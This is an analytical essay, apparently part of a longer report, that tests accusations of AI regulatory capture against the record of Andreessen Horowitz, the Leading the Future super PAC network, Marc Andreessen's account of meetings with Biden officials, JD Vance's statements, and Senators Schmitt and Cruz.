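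A joint statement published four months after the agenda fits that last possibility. In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz described incumbents as "out to strangle startup competition in the cradle". On November 1, they published *AI for Startups* with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that "Little Tech and Big Tech can work successfully together" and presented Microsoft's size as a benefit to startups, because only a very large company could afford to build the computing infrastructure that small ones rent.

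The four men wanted government to regulate only where the benefits exceeded the costs, including the burden on startups. They wanted rules to focus on how people apply and misuse AI, and they asked for protection of open-source models. They also argued that copyright law should not stop machines from learning from data, which would help anyone who trains a model, large or small. The statement doesn't mention regulatory capture.

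Such coalitions are normal in politics, and signing the statement did not oblige the firm to agree with Microsoft about everything. Startups rent computing power from Microsoft, and both sides said they had differences. But Microsoft, one of the largest technology companies, had signed a request for light regulation, as it had done in Brussels two years before. That is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which Big Tech wants heavy AI regulation and Little Tech resists it.

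One item in the statement, rules on the uses of AI, could work against small firms by burdening startups that build products with it, as with Microsoft's position in Brussels. The effect depends on what the rules require. A law that punishes criminals for misusing AI would cost an honest startup nothing, but mandatory audits of every medical AI product could be expensive for a startup while leaving the developer of the underlying model alone. Horowitz and colleagues focused mostly on bad actors and did not say who should carry the remaining duties.

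### Leading the Future

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed Leading the Future, a new network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections so long as they act independently of candidates. The network supports politicians of both parties who favour light AI regulation and opposes those who don't. Fortune reported at the launch that it would have $100 million and follow David Sacks's approach to regulation. The network also wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws.

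Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of campaign finance data. Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. The four gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's committees have disclosed. According to NOTUS, smaller donors include the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity.

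In April 2026, the network announced a larger total, saying that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). The public cannot check that figure because one affiliate, a nonprofit called Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. The total may also have included pledges. Brockman had been expected to give another $25 million, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to do so, calling the matter "so much of a distraction".

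The most important fact about Leading the Future for the 2024 accusation is that OpenAI's president, Brockman, helped fund it. Backing a network opposed to strict AI rules would have made little sense if OpenAI's leaders wanted such rules to keep startups out. Brockman gave his own money, not the company's. However, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, write that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found the network, so the connection went beyond one executive's private politics. This doesn't prove what OpenAI wanted in 2023, since Altman had publicly turned against prior approval by the time the network began. It does show that by 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, which had warned of a cartel of AI companies, and OpenAI's president wanted much the same thing from government.

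Leading the Future also looks more like corrosive capture than anything the safety advocates did in 2024, because it is an industry's effort to prevent or remove rules on itself. Whether this harmed the public depends on the rules. A startup has good reason to prefer one national standard to fifty state laws, but Hashim and Irwin say the network supported overriding state laws without an equivalent federal standard, which would reduce regulation as well as simplify it.

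The network's largest single target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. The act's safety duties apply to large developers of frontier models, so a campaign for small startups had no obvious reason to make him its main target. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic congressional primary in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

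The general election went worse. The network's largest expenditure on a competitive race, $4.8 million for Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate contest, failed to get her elected. Much of its other money went to candidates who were likely to win anyway. A week before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future even spent $200,000 on a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

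The spending was more mixed by party than the founders' endorsement of Trump might suggest. Of the $37.6 million in direct spending that Citation Needed counts, half supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining 22 percent opposed Democrats, but nearly all of it was spent against Bores, who was running against other Democrats. This split is roughly consistent with the agenda's pledge to judge politicians on one issue.

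By November 2026 the network had just over $20 million left. It had reported no new donations for the third quarter, and a spokesman for Conway said the investor regretted contributing. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. These results count against the idea that the industry had bought its preferred policy through elections. They are less informative about its influence on sitting politicians, who may avoid a subject because they don't want $8 million of advertising against them.

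### Self-interest and the cost of compliance

Critics of the firm make nearly the same charge against it that it makes against the frontier labs. Karpf argues that a16z is an investment portfolio and that its political positions follow from what it owns. In his account, it wants the cryptocurrency industry to regulate itself and the government to take a hands-off approach to AI because it holds companies in both fields. It opposes Big Tech when Big Tech competes with its AI startups but is happy for Big Tech to buy them. The firm's grievances do match its investments closely, and its joint statement with Microsoft, which came after Karpf's article, is the kind of thing his theory predicts.

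But Karpf's argument has the same limit as Andreessen's, since a financial motive does not show that a claim is false. If Andreessen wants people to discount the views of researchers who receive grants, he has little reason to object when they discount his own, since he has far more money at stake. It would be better to judge both sides' arguments by what a particular rule would do.

The firm answers that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, a point its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, has made repeatedly. The reasoning, which also underlies the idea of raising rivals' costs, is sound but incomplete. Many compliance costs are fixed. Someone has to read the law, write the required documents and answer the regulator's letters, whether the company has ten employees or ten thousand. If the work needs two full-time lawyers, a ten-person startup would have to increase its staff by a fifth,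 while a large company's headcount would hardly change.

The argument works only for rules that small firms have to follow. A state law on hiring software might apply to a startup in its first year. The federal reporting rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 would not have applied to one, because of its compute threshold. By Commerce's estimate, the paperwork would take each covered company about 333 hours a year, or roughly two months of one person's work. Even ten times that would cost little compared with the training run that triggered the duty. Perault's point is a good reason to exempt small companies from AI rules or lighten their duties, but a much weaker reason to campaign against rules that already exempt them.

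## The claim that Biden officials wanted only two or three AI companies

After the 2024 election, Marc Andreessen said Biden officials had told him that AI would be left to two or three large companies, which the government would control and shield from competition. If he is right, officials intended the kind of cartel he had earlier accused unnamed chief executives of seeking. The evidence is mainly the word of Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and the claim became stronger between July and December 2024.

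The story also does not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. Capture requires an effort by the industry, but in the founders' account no company asks the officials for anything, and safety advocates play no part. Legal Insurrection's *Tech Billionaire Tells Joe Rogan the Govt. Plan ‘to Control AI’* (2024), a post on a conservative blog, nonetheless called the plan "government regulatory capture". A government that favors certain companies on its own initiative may do as much damage as a captured one. But even if the founders' account of these meetings is fully accurate, it does not show that OpenAI or any safety group lobbied for such a plan.

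### How the story changed

Horowitz and Andreessen discussed their dealings with the White House in the July 16, 2024 podcast episode in which they announced their support for Trump. They said they had met Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, but had tried and failed to meet Biden. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile opinion piece from 2026, quotes the episode at length.

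Horowitz complained that people in the "inner core" of the White House thought they knew things nobody could know, including that startups would not be important and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models". He added that these officials had apparently never heard of distillation, a technique for training a small, cheap model on the outputs of a large one.

In that passage, the officials were making a forecast. Many people in the industry thought the same in 2024, because training a frontier model cost so much. Horowitz also treats it as a forecast in his reply. Distillation is a good reason to doubt that only rich companies will have capable models, but it would not help a startup that the government had forbidden to operate.

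Andreessen gave a much more alarming account to the podcaster Joe Rogan on November 26, three weeks after the election. He said officials had told him in meetings that spring that there would be two or three large companies under complete government control, and that the matter was "already finished". By his account, they also told him "don't even start startups", because there was "no way that we're going to permit that to happen". When Rogan asked what one does after such a meeting, Andreessen replied, "You go endorse Donald Trump!"

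In July, Andreessen had described Biden's proposed tax as the final straw. By November, he was telling a very large audience that the AI meetings were the main reason, though both could have influenced him. Other people then added to the story. Legal Insurrection wrote that he had walked out of a White House meeting, but that detail does not appear in any of the remarks it quotes.

Andreessen told the story again in December to the journalist Bari Weiss, and dated the meetings to May. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), he said that officials had told his firm "flat out" not to fund AI startups. In this version, the officials also promised to protect two or three big companies from competition, wrapping them in "a government cocoon" and dictating what they did. The promised protection makes the story useful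 to people who accuse the large AI companies of wanting regulation, since government control alone would be a burden. Andreessen was probably paraphrasing the officials, because he used "basically" in the same sentence as the cocoon and few officials would describe their own policy that way.

The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), published as edited excerpts, includes Horowitz's February 2026 account of an exchange with a White House official he did not name. Horowitz said he had argued that AI is mathematics, so restricting models meant outlawing some mathematics. By his account, the official answered, "Yes, we can do that," and said the government had done it in the 1940s with nuclear physics, some of which was still classified. Horowitz said he was astonished.

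This account is the most specific and the most believable. The United States did classify a great deal of nuclear research, and an official might well mention that to an investor who suggested that the government could not restrict knowledge. But the interviewer had asked about "plans to classify" AI, and by Horowitz's account the official said that the government had the power to do so ("we can do that"), not that it planned to.

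The differences may have innocent explanations. The founders attended several meetings and may have been recalling different ones. They may also have been more careful in July, when Biden was still president and seeking a second term. The second explanation is weaker, because they were using the same episode to endorse his opponent, and an official's threat to ban AI startups would have been their best argument. It is at least as likely that the story changed from a prediction to a threat as they retold it.

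### Who was in the room

If Sullivan or Zients told an investor that the government would not permit AI startups, that would be strong evidence of White House policy, but the same words from a junior aide might reflect only the aide's opinion. In the July podcast, Horowitz named senior officials the firm had met, without saying which of them held the views he described. Andreessen told Weiss about young staff who were "radicalized" and "out for blood". TechCrunch pointed out in December 2024 that the public did not know whom he had met or how others present would recall the conversation.

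Two witnesses are better than one, but Andreessen and Horowitz are not independent. They run the same firm, had the same investments at stake and discussed the subject together in public before giving these accounts. By December Andreessen also had a role in the presidential transition. He told Weiss that he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida, and had helped interview candidates for official posts. *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, published by Weiss's outlet, The Free Press, discloses that he and his wife were small seed investors in the company.

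Weiss asked Sam Altman about the claim soon afterwards. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* quotes him as saying, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." He said that OpenAI had been in a room with the administration and other AI companies, but that nobody had proposed that only a few companies should build AI and then do as the government told them.

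Altman had an obvious reason to deny the claim, since OpenAI would surely have been one of the two or three companies, but he had much less reason to protect Biden's officials. He called the administration "not that effective" and doubted that it was competent enough to carry out such a scheme, though he praised Raimondo. He was also on good terms with Trump, the incoming president, and had confirmed a $1 million donation to his inaugural fund. His denial is evidence against a settled plan, because officials would at some point have had to tell the companies that were to work closely with the government, but it can't establish what somebody said to Andreessen in a different meeting.

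Ben Buchanan, formerly the White House's special adviser on AI, responded on Ezra Klein's podcast in March 2025. As a former official, he has an interest in how people remember these meetings. He is a more reliable source on what the administration was trying to do than on everything his colleagues may have said to investors.

Altman's interview also suggests how an honest misunderstanding could have arisen. He told Weiss that safety rules for the most powerful systems "should only affect OpenAI and a small handful of others". An official defending the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 would probably have said something similar to reassure startups. An investor who already expected a cartel might have taken this to mean that there would be only a handful of companies. This is a guess, but it would explain the July version without anyone having lied, though it would not explain officials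 saying flatly that they would not permit startups.

### What the administration published

If the White House had decided by May 2024 to limit AI to two or three companies, open-weight models would have been the first obstacle, because a startup can download a capable one and use it without permission from the company that trained it.

Executive Order 14110 had required the Commerce Department to study whether the government should restrict open-weight models. The department worked on the question through the spring, when the alleged meetings took place, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on July 30, two weeks after the founders' podcast. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and build the expertise to act if the evidence changed. It also listed among the benefits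 of open-weight models that they spread control of the market beyond a few large developers.

The report came from Raimondo's department, and she was one of the three officials the founders said they had met. If she had told them that the government would limit AI to a few companies, her department would have been undermining that plan within weeks. However, the department said the evidence could not rule out a need to restrict open models later, and an investor deciding whether to fund a company for ten years could reasonably worry about that.

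Commerce's proposed reporting rule, which it expected to cover 15 companies, is also hard to square with a market of two or three.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, went further than Commerce in favour of open models. In July 2024 its technology staff wrote that open-weight models could encourage innovation and competition and reduce costs. The commission was also investigating the deals most likely to produce a market of two or three companies, in which large cloud companies financed the leading labs. In January 2024 it had ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over information about their investments and partnerships. A year later, its staff warned in a report that such deals could lock in the AI developers and make it harder for startups to get computing power and skilled engineers.

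The Federal Trade Commission makes its own decisions, so its views don't prove what White House staff thought. But Biden chose its chair, Lina Khan, and kept her in place while she questioned the companies his officials allegedly planned to protect.

One part of the administration's record looks a little like Andreessen's description, in that two large AI companies worked closely with the government. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Commerce Department's new AI Safety Institute test their frontier models early. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* calls this a voluntary arrangement for basic, standardised tests, with no means of enforcement. The agreements did not stop anyone else from releasing a model, and they gave the institute no power to dictate what the two companies did.

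All of this is good evidence of the administration's policy in 2024, but much weaker evidence of what was said in a private conversation. Officials sometimes suggest ideas that their colleagues reject, and some exaggerate their influence. A plan for a second Biden term might also not appear in documents from the first. The published record makes it unlikely that the administration had adopted the plan Andreessen described, but someone who worked there may still have told him that it should.

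### Control of frontier models under Trump

The claim was still circulating after Biden left office. In March 2026, the Media Research Center (2026), a conservative advocacy group, repeated the quotation about the cocoon as a warning about Biden. By then Trump, whom Andreessen had endorsed, had punished Anthropic, a large AI company, by ordering the government to stop using its technology.

Trump's officials later did something closer to what the founders had feared. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's original AI policy, argued that the voluntary order of June 2026 on frontier models was compulsory licensing in practice. Techdirt quotes his reasons: the administration had revoked public access to Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears, and OpenAI had limited GPT 5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Ball wrote that nobody, including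 the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

The restrictions still did not amount to a policy of allowing only two or three companies. They fell on the leading labs, left most startups alone, and may for a time have helped competitors catch up. But they weaken the argument from the published record. If a voluntary order could turn into something like a licence within weeks under Trump, Biden's voluntary testing could have done the same, and it was reasonable for the founders to ask where it might lead.

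Techdirt found no public sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted their choice of president, and it argues instead that they had wanted access all along. In July 2024 they did complain at length that Biden would not see them and that Gary Gensler, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had turned down at least half a dozen requests for a meeting. Trump had given them a three-hour dinner. Techdirt also cites the investor Jason Calacanis, who was asked why Silicon Valley had been so upset with Biden and answered, "Because Biden didn't return their calls." Calacanis was speaking about investors in general. The founders' silence about Trump is poor evidence of what an official said in May 2024, but better evidence that government control of AI companies was not enough by itself to turn them against a president.

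## JD Vance's statements on AI safety and Big Tech

JD Vance's statements on AI rules are on the public record, unlike Andreessen's account of what officials told him, which depends on his memory. On July 11, 2024, Vance, then a senator from Ohio, made the regulatory capture accusation in a few minutes of remarks at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. Four days later Trump chose him as his running mate, and opponents of AI regulation celebrated. Vance had made a cruder version of the accusation on X that March, when he tied it to left-wing bias in chatbots.

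### The hearing of July 2024

The Senate Commerce Committee hearing was mainly about a federal privacy law. According to the committee's official record, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025), Vance began by accepting that AI has dangers. His example was that more believable chatbots could help predators prey on children online, which he called a real and bipartisan worry. But he feared that this "legitimate concern" was justifying overregulation that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have" and keep out new companies.

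Vance said that chief executives, especially those of larger technology companies, very often came to talk about "the terrible safety dangers" of AI and urged Congress to regulate as fast as possible. If Congress acted "under duress from the current incumbents", he said, the result would favour them and not the American consumer.

Vance's observation was true of at least Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate for AI licensing 14 months earlier. But Vance's conclusion doesn't follow, because who gains from a rule depends on what it requires and whom it covers. He named no bill whose terms could be checked, and no company or AI safety group.

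His example also fits the argument badly. The licensing Altman had proposed was not meant to stop predators, and Vance supported regulation to protect children. Axios (2024) lists him as a co-sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act. Large platforms can presumably afford to comply with such a law more easily than small ones, but he evidently thought the harm was serious enough to justify it.

Vance's wording was more careful than many summaries of it. He said he "cannot help but worry" about the effect of rules that incumbents wanted, but he did not say that the executives were lying or that they wanted to shut out competitors. Yet the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #39* reported that he had accused Big Tech of overstating the risks to justify rules that would stifle competition. Nicholas Welch, an editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk, took him to mean that AI companies were talking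 up catastrophic risks to secure "cushy regulations for themselves". Of the four questions, Vance answered the first (did the companies ask?), assumed an answer to the second (would rivals suffer more?) and left the third, about intent, open.

Minutes before Vance spoke, another witness, Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, had described the companies' lobbying differently. She told Senator Amy Klobuchar that some big technology companies were arguing in policy briefs that regulators should look only at what a model produces and ignore how the company trained it. Kak thought this served only the companies' interests. If she was right, they were trying to narrow the rules, as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had done in Brussels. Vance did not ask her about it. No AI safety group had a witness on the panel, although the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, submitted a written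 statement.

### Morgan Reed and the App Association

Vance put his questions to Morgan Reed, president of ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small and medium-sized app developers and makers of connected devices. Reed said he completely agreed, but his explanation was milder than the charge. He said any company with large compliance resources will look for ways to be ready to comply, because it faces risks worth billions or trillions of dollars. Preparing for a rule is different from seeking one to hurt competitors. Reed then described how a small business could use AI to check three years of bookkeeping to see whether it was buying stock at the wrong time. He gave Vance no example of a company lobbying for an AI rule or of a startup harmed by one.

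Reed was more specific with the next questioner, Eric Schmitt of Missouri, who made the accusation more harshly. Reed mentioned calls for a federal agency to license large language models, and predicted that the companies able to get licences would "just happen to be" the ones worth trillions of dollars. That description fit Microsoft and Google but not OpenAI, whose chief executive had made the best-known of those calls.

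In his written testimony, Reed opposed licensing as an artificial barrier that would hurt small businesses most. In the same section, he defended the largest companies in the market, arguing that government should not discourage Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already rent out computing power, from building and selling their own AI models. He objected to the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the big cloud companies' deals with AI labs, and wrote that his members did not want early antitrust intervention.

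This is a reasonable position for somebody who represents app makers. They mostly build on models and computing power that others provide, so they want those services to be good and cheap. Reed also cited some evidence that the market was competitive. In a survey of enterprises that use large language models, only 3 percent relied on a single model and 83 percent used three or more. But if small developers are content with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, their views are weak support for the claim that incumbents are the problem.

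Reed's evidence about the burden of compliance came from privacy law. Google's chief privacy officer had told the same committee in 2018 that the company spent "hundreds of years of human time" complying with Europe's General Data Protection Regulation. In written answers after the hearing, Reed cited a 2018 study which found that venture investment in European technology companies fell by more than half shortly after the regulation took effect. These figures support the worry that broad rules burden young companies. They are weak evidence about rules with a high compute threshold, because the European law applies to almost any business that handles personal data.

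Reed did not want small firms exempted from the privacy bill before the committee. He argued that an exempt company might lose the bill's protection against state laws and have to follow 19 different ones. Small companies can therefore prefer a federal rule that covers them to one that exempts them, a possibility Vance ignored in his argument.

When Vance looked for support for the view that regulation helps giant technology companies, he got it from the App Association, which Apple had largely funded. Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, says that Apple provided more than half of the group's estimated $9 million in sponsorship revenue in 2020. Four former employees told Bloomberg that Apple also influenced the group's policy positions, according to PYMNTS.

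Reed's connection to Apple doesn't make him wrong. The funding figure was four years old by then, and Apple was not a frontier lab and had not led the calls for licensing. His objection to antitrust action serves Apple's interests more than his objection to licensing. Udbhav Tiwari of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had no such connection to Apple, and his written testimony also warned against "restrictive licensing regimes" that could stifle small companies and open-source developers. Mozilla builds open-source software, so it had an interest too. But Tiwari also asked for a comprehensive privacy law and strong oversight by regulators, which shows that someone can oppose licensing and still support regulation.

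### The posts on X and "The solution is open source"

Vance's posts in March 2024 came out of an argument on X between the investors Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, about whether powerful models should be open or closed. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) covers the dispute, in which Khosla asked whether Andreessen would "open source the Manhattan Project". Vance replied to Khosla.

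The Star's *JD Vance wants to make Silicon Valley great again* (2024), a column by Parmy Olson of Bloomberg, quotes Vance's posts. He complained about diversity programmes in technology companies and left-wing bias in tools such as Google's Gemini. He called efforts to make AI safer an "obvious effort to entrench insane left-wing businesses". In these posts he alleged a purpose, making in full the accusation that he softened in July.

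Vance's statements also combine two complaints, that AI companies want regulation to protect them from competitors and that these companies are politically biased. Either could be true without the other, though there is some logic to combining them. If regulation leaves only a few AI companies, their biases will reach everybody, and people who dislike those biases will have no alternative. This gave conservatives who had no interest in the economics of entry barriers a reason to care about them. But an AI model that gets history wrong for political reasons is evidence of bias, not of why Khosla or OpenAI worried about safety.

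Vance defended open-weight models as the best protection against bias, the Center for AI Safety reports. Anyone can retrain such a model to remove a slant or add one, so open weights offer choice more than neutrality. In 2024 this approach also depended heavily on Meta, the biggest American company releasing open-weight models. Vance had said in February that Facebook, which Meta owns, and Google had "really distorted our political process".

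After Trump picked Vance, the slogan "The solution is open source" began to circulate as a quotation from the July hearing. VentureBeat (2024) traced it to a post by an X user called Tetsuo, could not find the words in a transcript, and suggested that they might be a summary. The official record shows that Vance never mentioned open source at the hearing. The slogan most likely comes from the March exchange, since it matches what he was arguing then. Other people were using nearly the same words, which probably added to the confusion. Bindu Reddy, who runs the AI company Abacus AI, praised his hearing remarks and added her own view that the solution was, "of course", open source.

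Mistakenly placing the slogan in July changes its meaning. In March, Vance offered open models as an answer to political bias. Placed in July, the slogan becomes an answer to the danger he had just described, predators using chatbots. That is a bad answer, because predators can download open models too.

### Support for Lina Khan and breaking up Google

Vance's record on competition gives some reason to think his concern about incumbents was sincere. In February 2024 he said that Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan was one of the few people in the Biden administration doing a good job. Axios notes that most of his Republican colleagues railed against her and sided with business. The same month he wrote that it was "time to break Google up".

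The Verge adds that he wrote this in reply to a claim that Google News was citing more left-leaning sources. A few days later, at an event on antitrust policy, he worried that Google could sway voters through its search results about President Biden's competence. His case against Google, like his earlier case against AI safety, was partly political.

*J.D. Vance, the Tech Oligarchs' Populist* (Wright, 2024) cites a New York Times description of Vance as both a passionate supporter of "reining in Big Tech" and a strong sceptic of AI regulation. The Times also reported that he had never directly addressed the apparent conflict. The two views can be compatible for someone who wants more competitors, because antitrust law restrains firms that are already dominant, while licensing restrains firms that want to enter. The Los Angeles Times (2024) explained his praise for Khan in this way.

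That defence doesn't extend to a rule that applies only to the largest developers, such as the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110. Someone who wants to weaken incumbents has little reason to oppose such a rule, and Vance did not say at the hearing whether he would accept one.

Reed disagreed with Vance about Khan. Shortly before Vance's turn, Reed told Senator Ted Budd that her commission's proposed merger rule was "terrible" because it would in effect cap a startup's value at $119 million and discourage investors, but Vance didn't mention this.

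Vance's position on China is harder to defend. He considered China the biggest threat to the United States and argued that light regulation would help America compete with it. Wright points out that anyone can copy an open model and that China was doing a lot of copying. Restricting American open models might not have stopped China from building its own, but Vance still had to explain how the United States could release models openly and keep a lasting lead over China.

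### Vance's investors

Vance had worked in venture capital, and some of the accusation's main promoters had helped his career. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook, gave him his first venture capital job, invested in his first fund and donated $15 million to his 2022 Senate campaign. Third Way's *Who Has JD Vance’s Ear on AI and Should We Be Concerned?* (2024), a memo from a centre-left think tank, lists further connections. Andreessen invested in Vance's own firm, Narya Capital. Thiel introduced Vance in 2021 to David Sacks, who then donated to his campaign and raised money for it. According to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, Thiel, Sacks and Elon Musk lobbied Trump to choose Vance as his running mate in 2024.

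Andreessen had published his essay on bootleggers nine months before Vance's posts, so Vance may well have picked up the argument from him or from others in this circle. He could also have reached it on his own, since startup investors often worry about incumbents and Vance had spent six years at three venture firms.

Third Way concludes that Vance's views on Big Tech may be "principled or self-serving", and his record supports both readings. Thiel has long called Google a monopoly, so Vance's attack on the company pleased his most important backer. But Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also invested in Narya. Vance's support for Khan could also have cost his friends money, given Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about blocked acquisitions. He probably would not have supported her if he were simply doing what his investors wanted.

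Thiel's connections also cut across the supposed divide between startup investors and AI companies, because he had mentored Altman and invested in him.

### The Paris speech and after

As vice president, Vance took the argument to the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and thought such conferences were often too averse to risk. From the New World, a newsletter that opposes AI regulation, quotes him as saying that restricting AI development would "unfairly benefit incumbents in the space" and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The previous July he had worried that rules written under pressure from incumbents would favour them, but in Paris he extended the argument to restrictions in general, whoever had asked for them.

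This point was awkward to make in Europe, because American incumbents had asked in Brussels for rules much closer to the light regulation Vance recommended than to the EU's AI Act. Scores of countries signed a declaration at the summit calling for safe and trustworthy AI, among other things, but the United States did not (Fortune, 2025).

From the New World praised the speech and blamed the Biden administration's policy on "the AI Safety movement". In the passage it quotes, Vance criticised incumbents, not the movement. By then, his supporters were linking companies to safety advocates, which he had not done at the Senate hearing.

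Vance also promised that the administration would ensure that AI systems developed in America were "free from ideological bias". He reminded the audience of image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, found this promise hard to reconcile with Vance's calls for limited regulation and free speech. A government that guarantees unbiased AI has to decide what counts as bias and how to test for it. Those tests would add to compliance costs, and large companies would find them easier to pass.

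In March 2025 Vance spoke at the American Dynamism Summit, which Andreessen Horowitz organises. A reporter had suggested that his Paris speech exposed a conflict between technology optimists and the populist right. Vance answered that he was "a proud member of both tribes" and that the worry rested on a faulty premise (Washington Times, 2025). The capture accusation is useful to somebody in that position. Populists distrust big companies and the optimists distrust regulators, so a politician can side with both groups if the big companies are the ones who want regulation.

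Vance's later remarks relied less on the regulatory capture argument. At a Bitcoin conference in 2025, he discussed the idea that cryptocurrency is a conservative technology and AI a left-leaning or even "communist" one. He said this might be too simple but saw some truth in it, because smart left-wing people in technology tended to choose AI, according to eWeek's *JD Vance at Bitcoin Event Weighs In*. That June, the comedian Theo Von asked him about a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating AI. Vance said he could "go both ways", since he did not want "California's progressive regulations" to control the technology (Media Matters' *Theo Von calls AI provision in GOP's One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025)). He objected to the politics of the people who wrote the rules, and did not claim in that answer that the rules helped large companies.

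In the autumn of 2025, Vance criticised Altman by name over pornography, after OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica. Gizmodo quotes Vance as saying that if AI helps people "come up with increasingly weird porn, that's bad". As in 2024, when he mentioned predators, he was most ready to see danger in AI when it violated moral standards or threatened children.

Security was the other exception. In Paris, Vance had also spoken about protecting American AI technologies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, took this to mean guarding models' parameters and the secrets behind them from theft. In *Emergency blog post*, he hoped that both parties could agree on security even though "safety" had acquired a bad reputation in some circles. Guarding parameters is in tension with Vance's support for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Vance could consistently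 want the most capable models guarded and the rest published, but somebody would then have to decide which models to guard, much as a licensing agency would.

In 2026 the administration in which Vance served restricted Fable 5 and GPT 5.6. The restrictions first affected Anthropic and OpenAI, the kind of incumbents that Vance had expected regulation to protect.

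## Senate Republicans and conservative think tanks

Vance was one of three Republican senators who made the accusation at the Commerce Committee hearing of July 11, 2024. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, raised it in his opening statement, and Eric Schmitt of Missouri put it more harshly a few minutes after Vance. On July 31 Cruz gave a step-by-step account of how AI companies were capturing the government. His account is easier to test than Vance's remarks because it includes claims about staffing and legislation.

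### Schmitt's "unholy alliance"

Schmitt argued that "big tech supports these proposals" because large companies could cope with sweeping rules and small firms could not. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record of the hearing, he then alleged "an unholy alliance" between the Biden administration and big technology companies to keep out future rivals.

Vance had worried about the effect of rules that incumbents wanted. Schmitt claimed to know why they wanted them, but his only evidence was that small firms would find the rules harder to follow. He named no company that supported a particular proposal. The one measure he described, an effort by the Federal Communications Commission to regulate AI in political advertising, had little to do with keeping startups out of the AI market. He saw it as a way to silence the administration's opponents.

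Some of the biggest technology companies were lobbying on Schmitt's side. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 news report quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta that included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, some smaller startups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had called himself "freaked out" by frontier models in 2023, but by 2024 he co-chaired the House's AI task force and doubted that Congress had to crack down.

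Microsoft is better evidence for Schmitt's claim. Its president, Brad Smith, called a 2023 plan to license advanced models "a strong and positive step", according to the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. But the plan came from Josh Hawley, Missouri's other Republican senator, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, not from the Biden administration. Biden's Federal Trade Commission was also investigating Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which suggests that the administration and the company were not allies.

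### Cruz's account of regulatory capture

On July 11 Cruz said that governments throughout history "overstated risk in order to protect incumbent operators". He made a similar complaint about the privacy bill before the committee, which he thought would help giant companies at the expense of small ones. His charge against AI companies was thus part of a general view about regulation.

His prepared remarks for July 31, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, describe a sequence:

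1. Rich AI founders, and the companies allied with them, "hype up" the power and danger of what they have invented.
2. Their companies "systematically place former employees inside the government", in both Congress and the executive branch.
3. Those people write frameworks and bills about how to use the companies' products responsibly.
4. The companies "dutifully applaud" the new bureaucracy.

Cruz called this "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture". He predicted that Congress would knowingly protect large incumbents.

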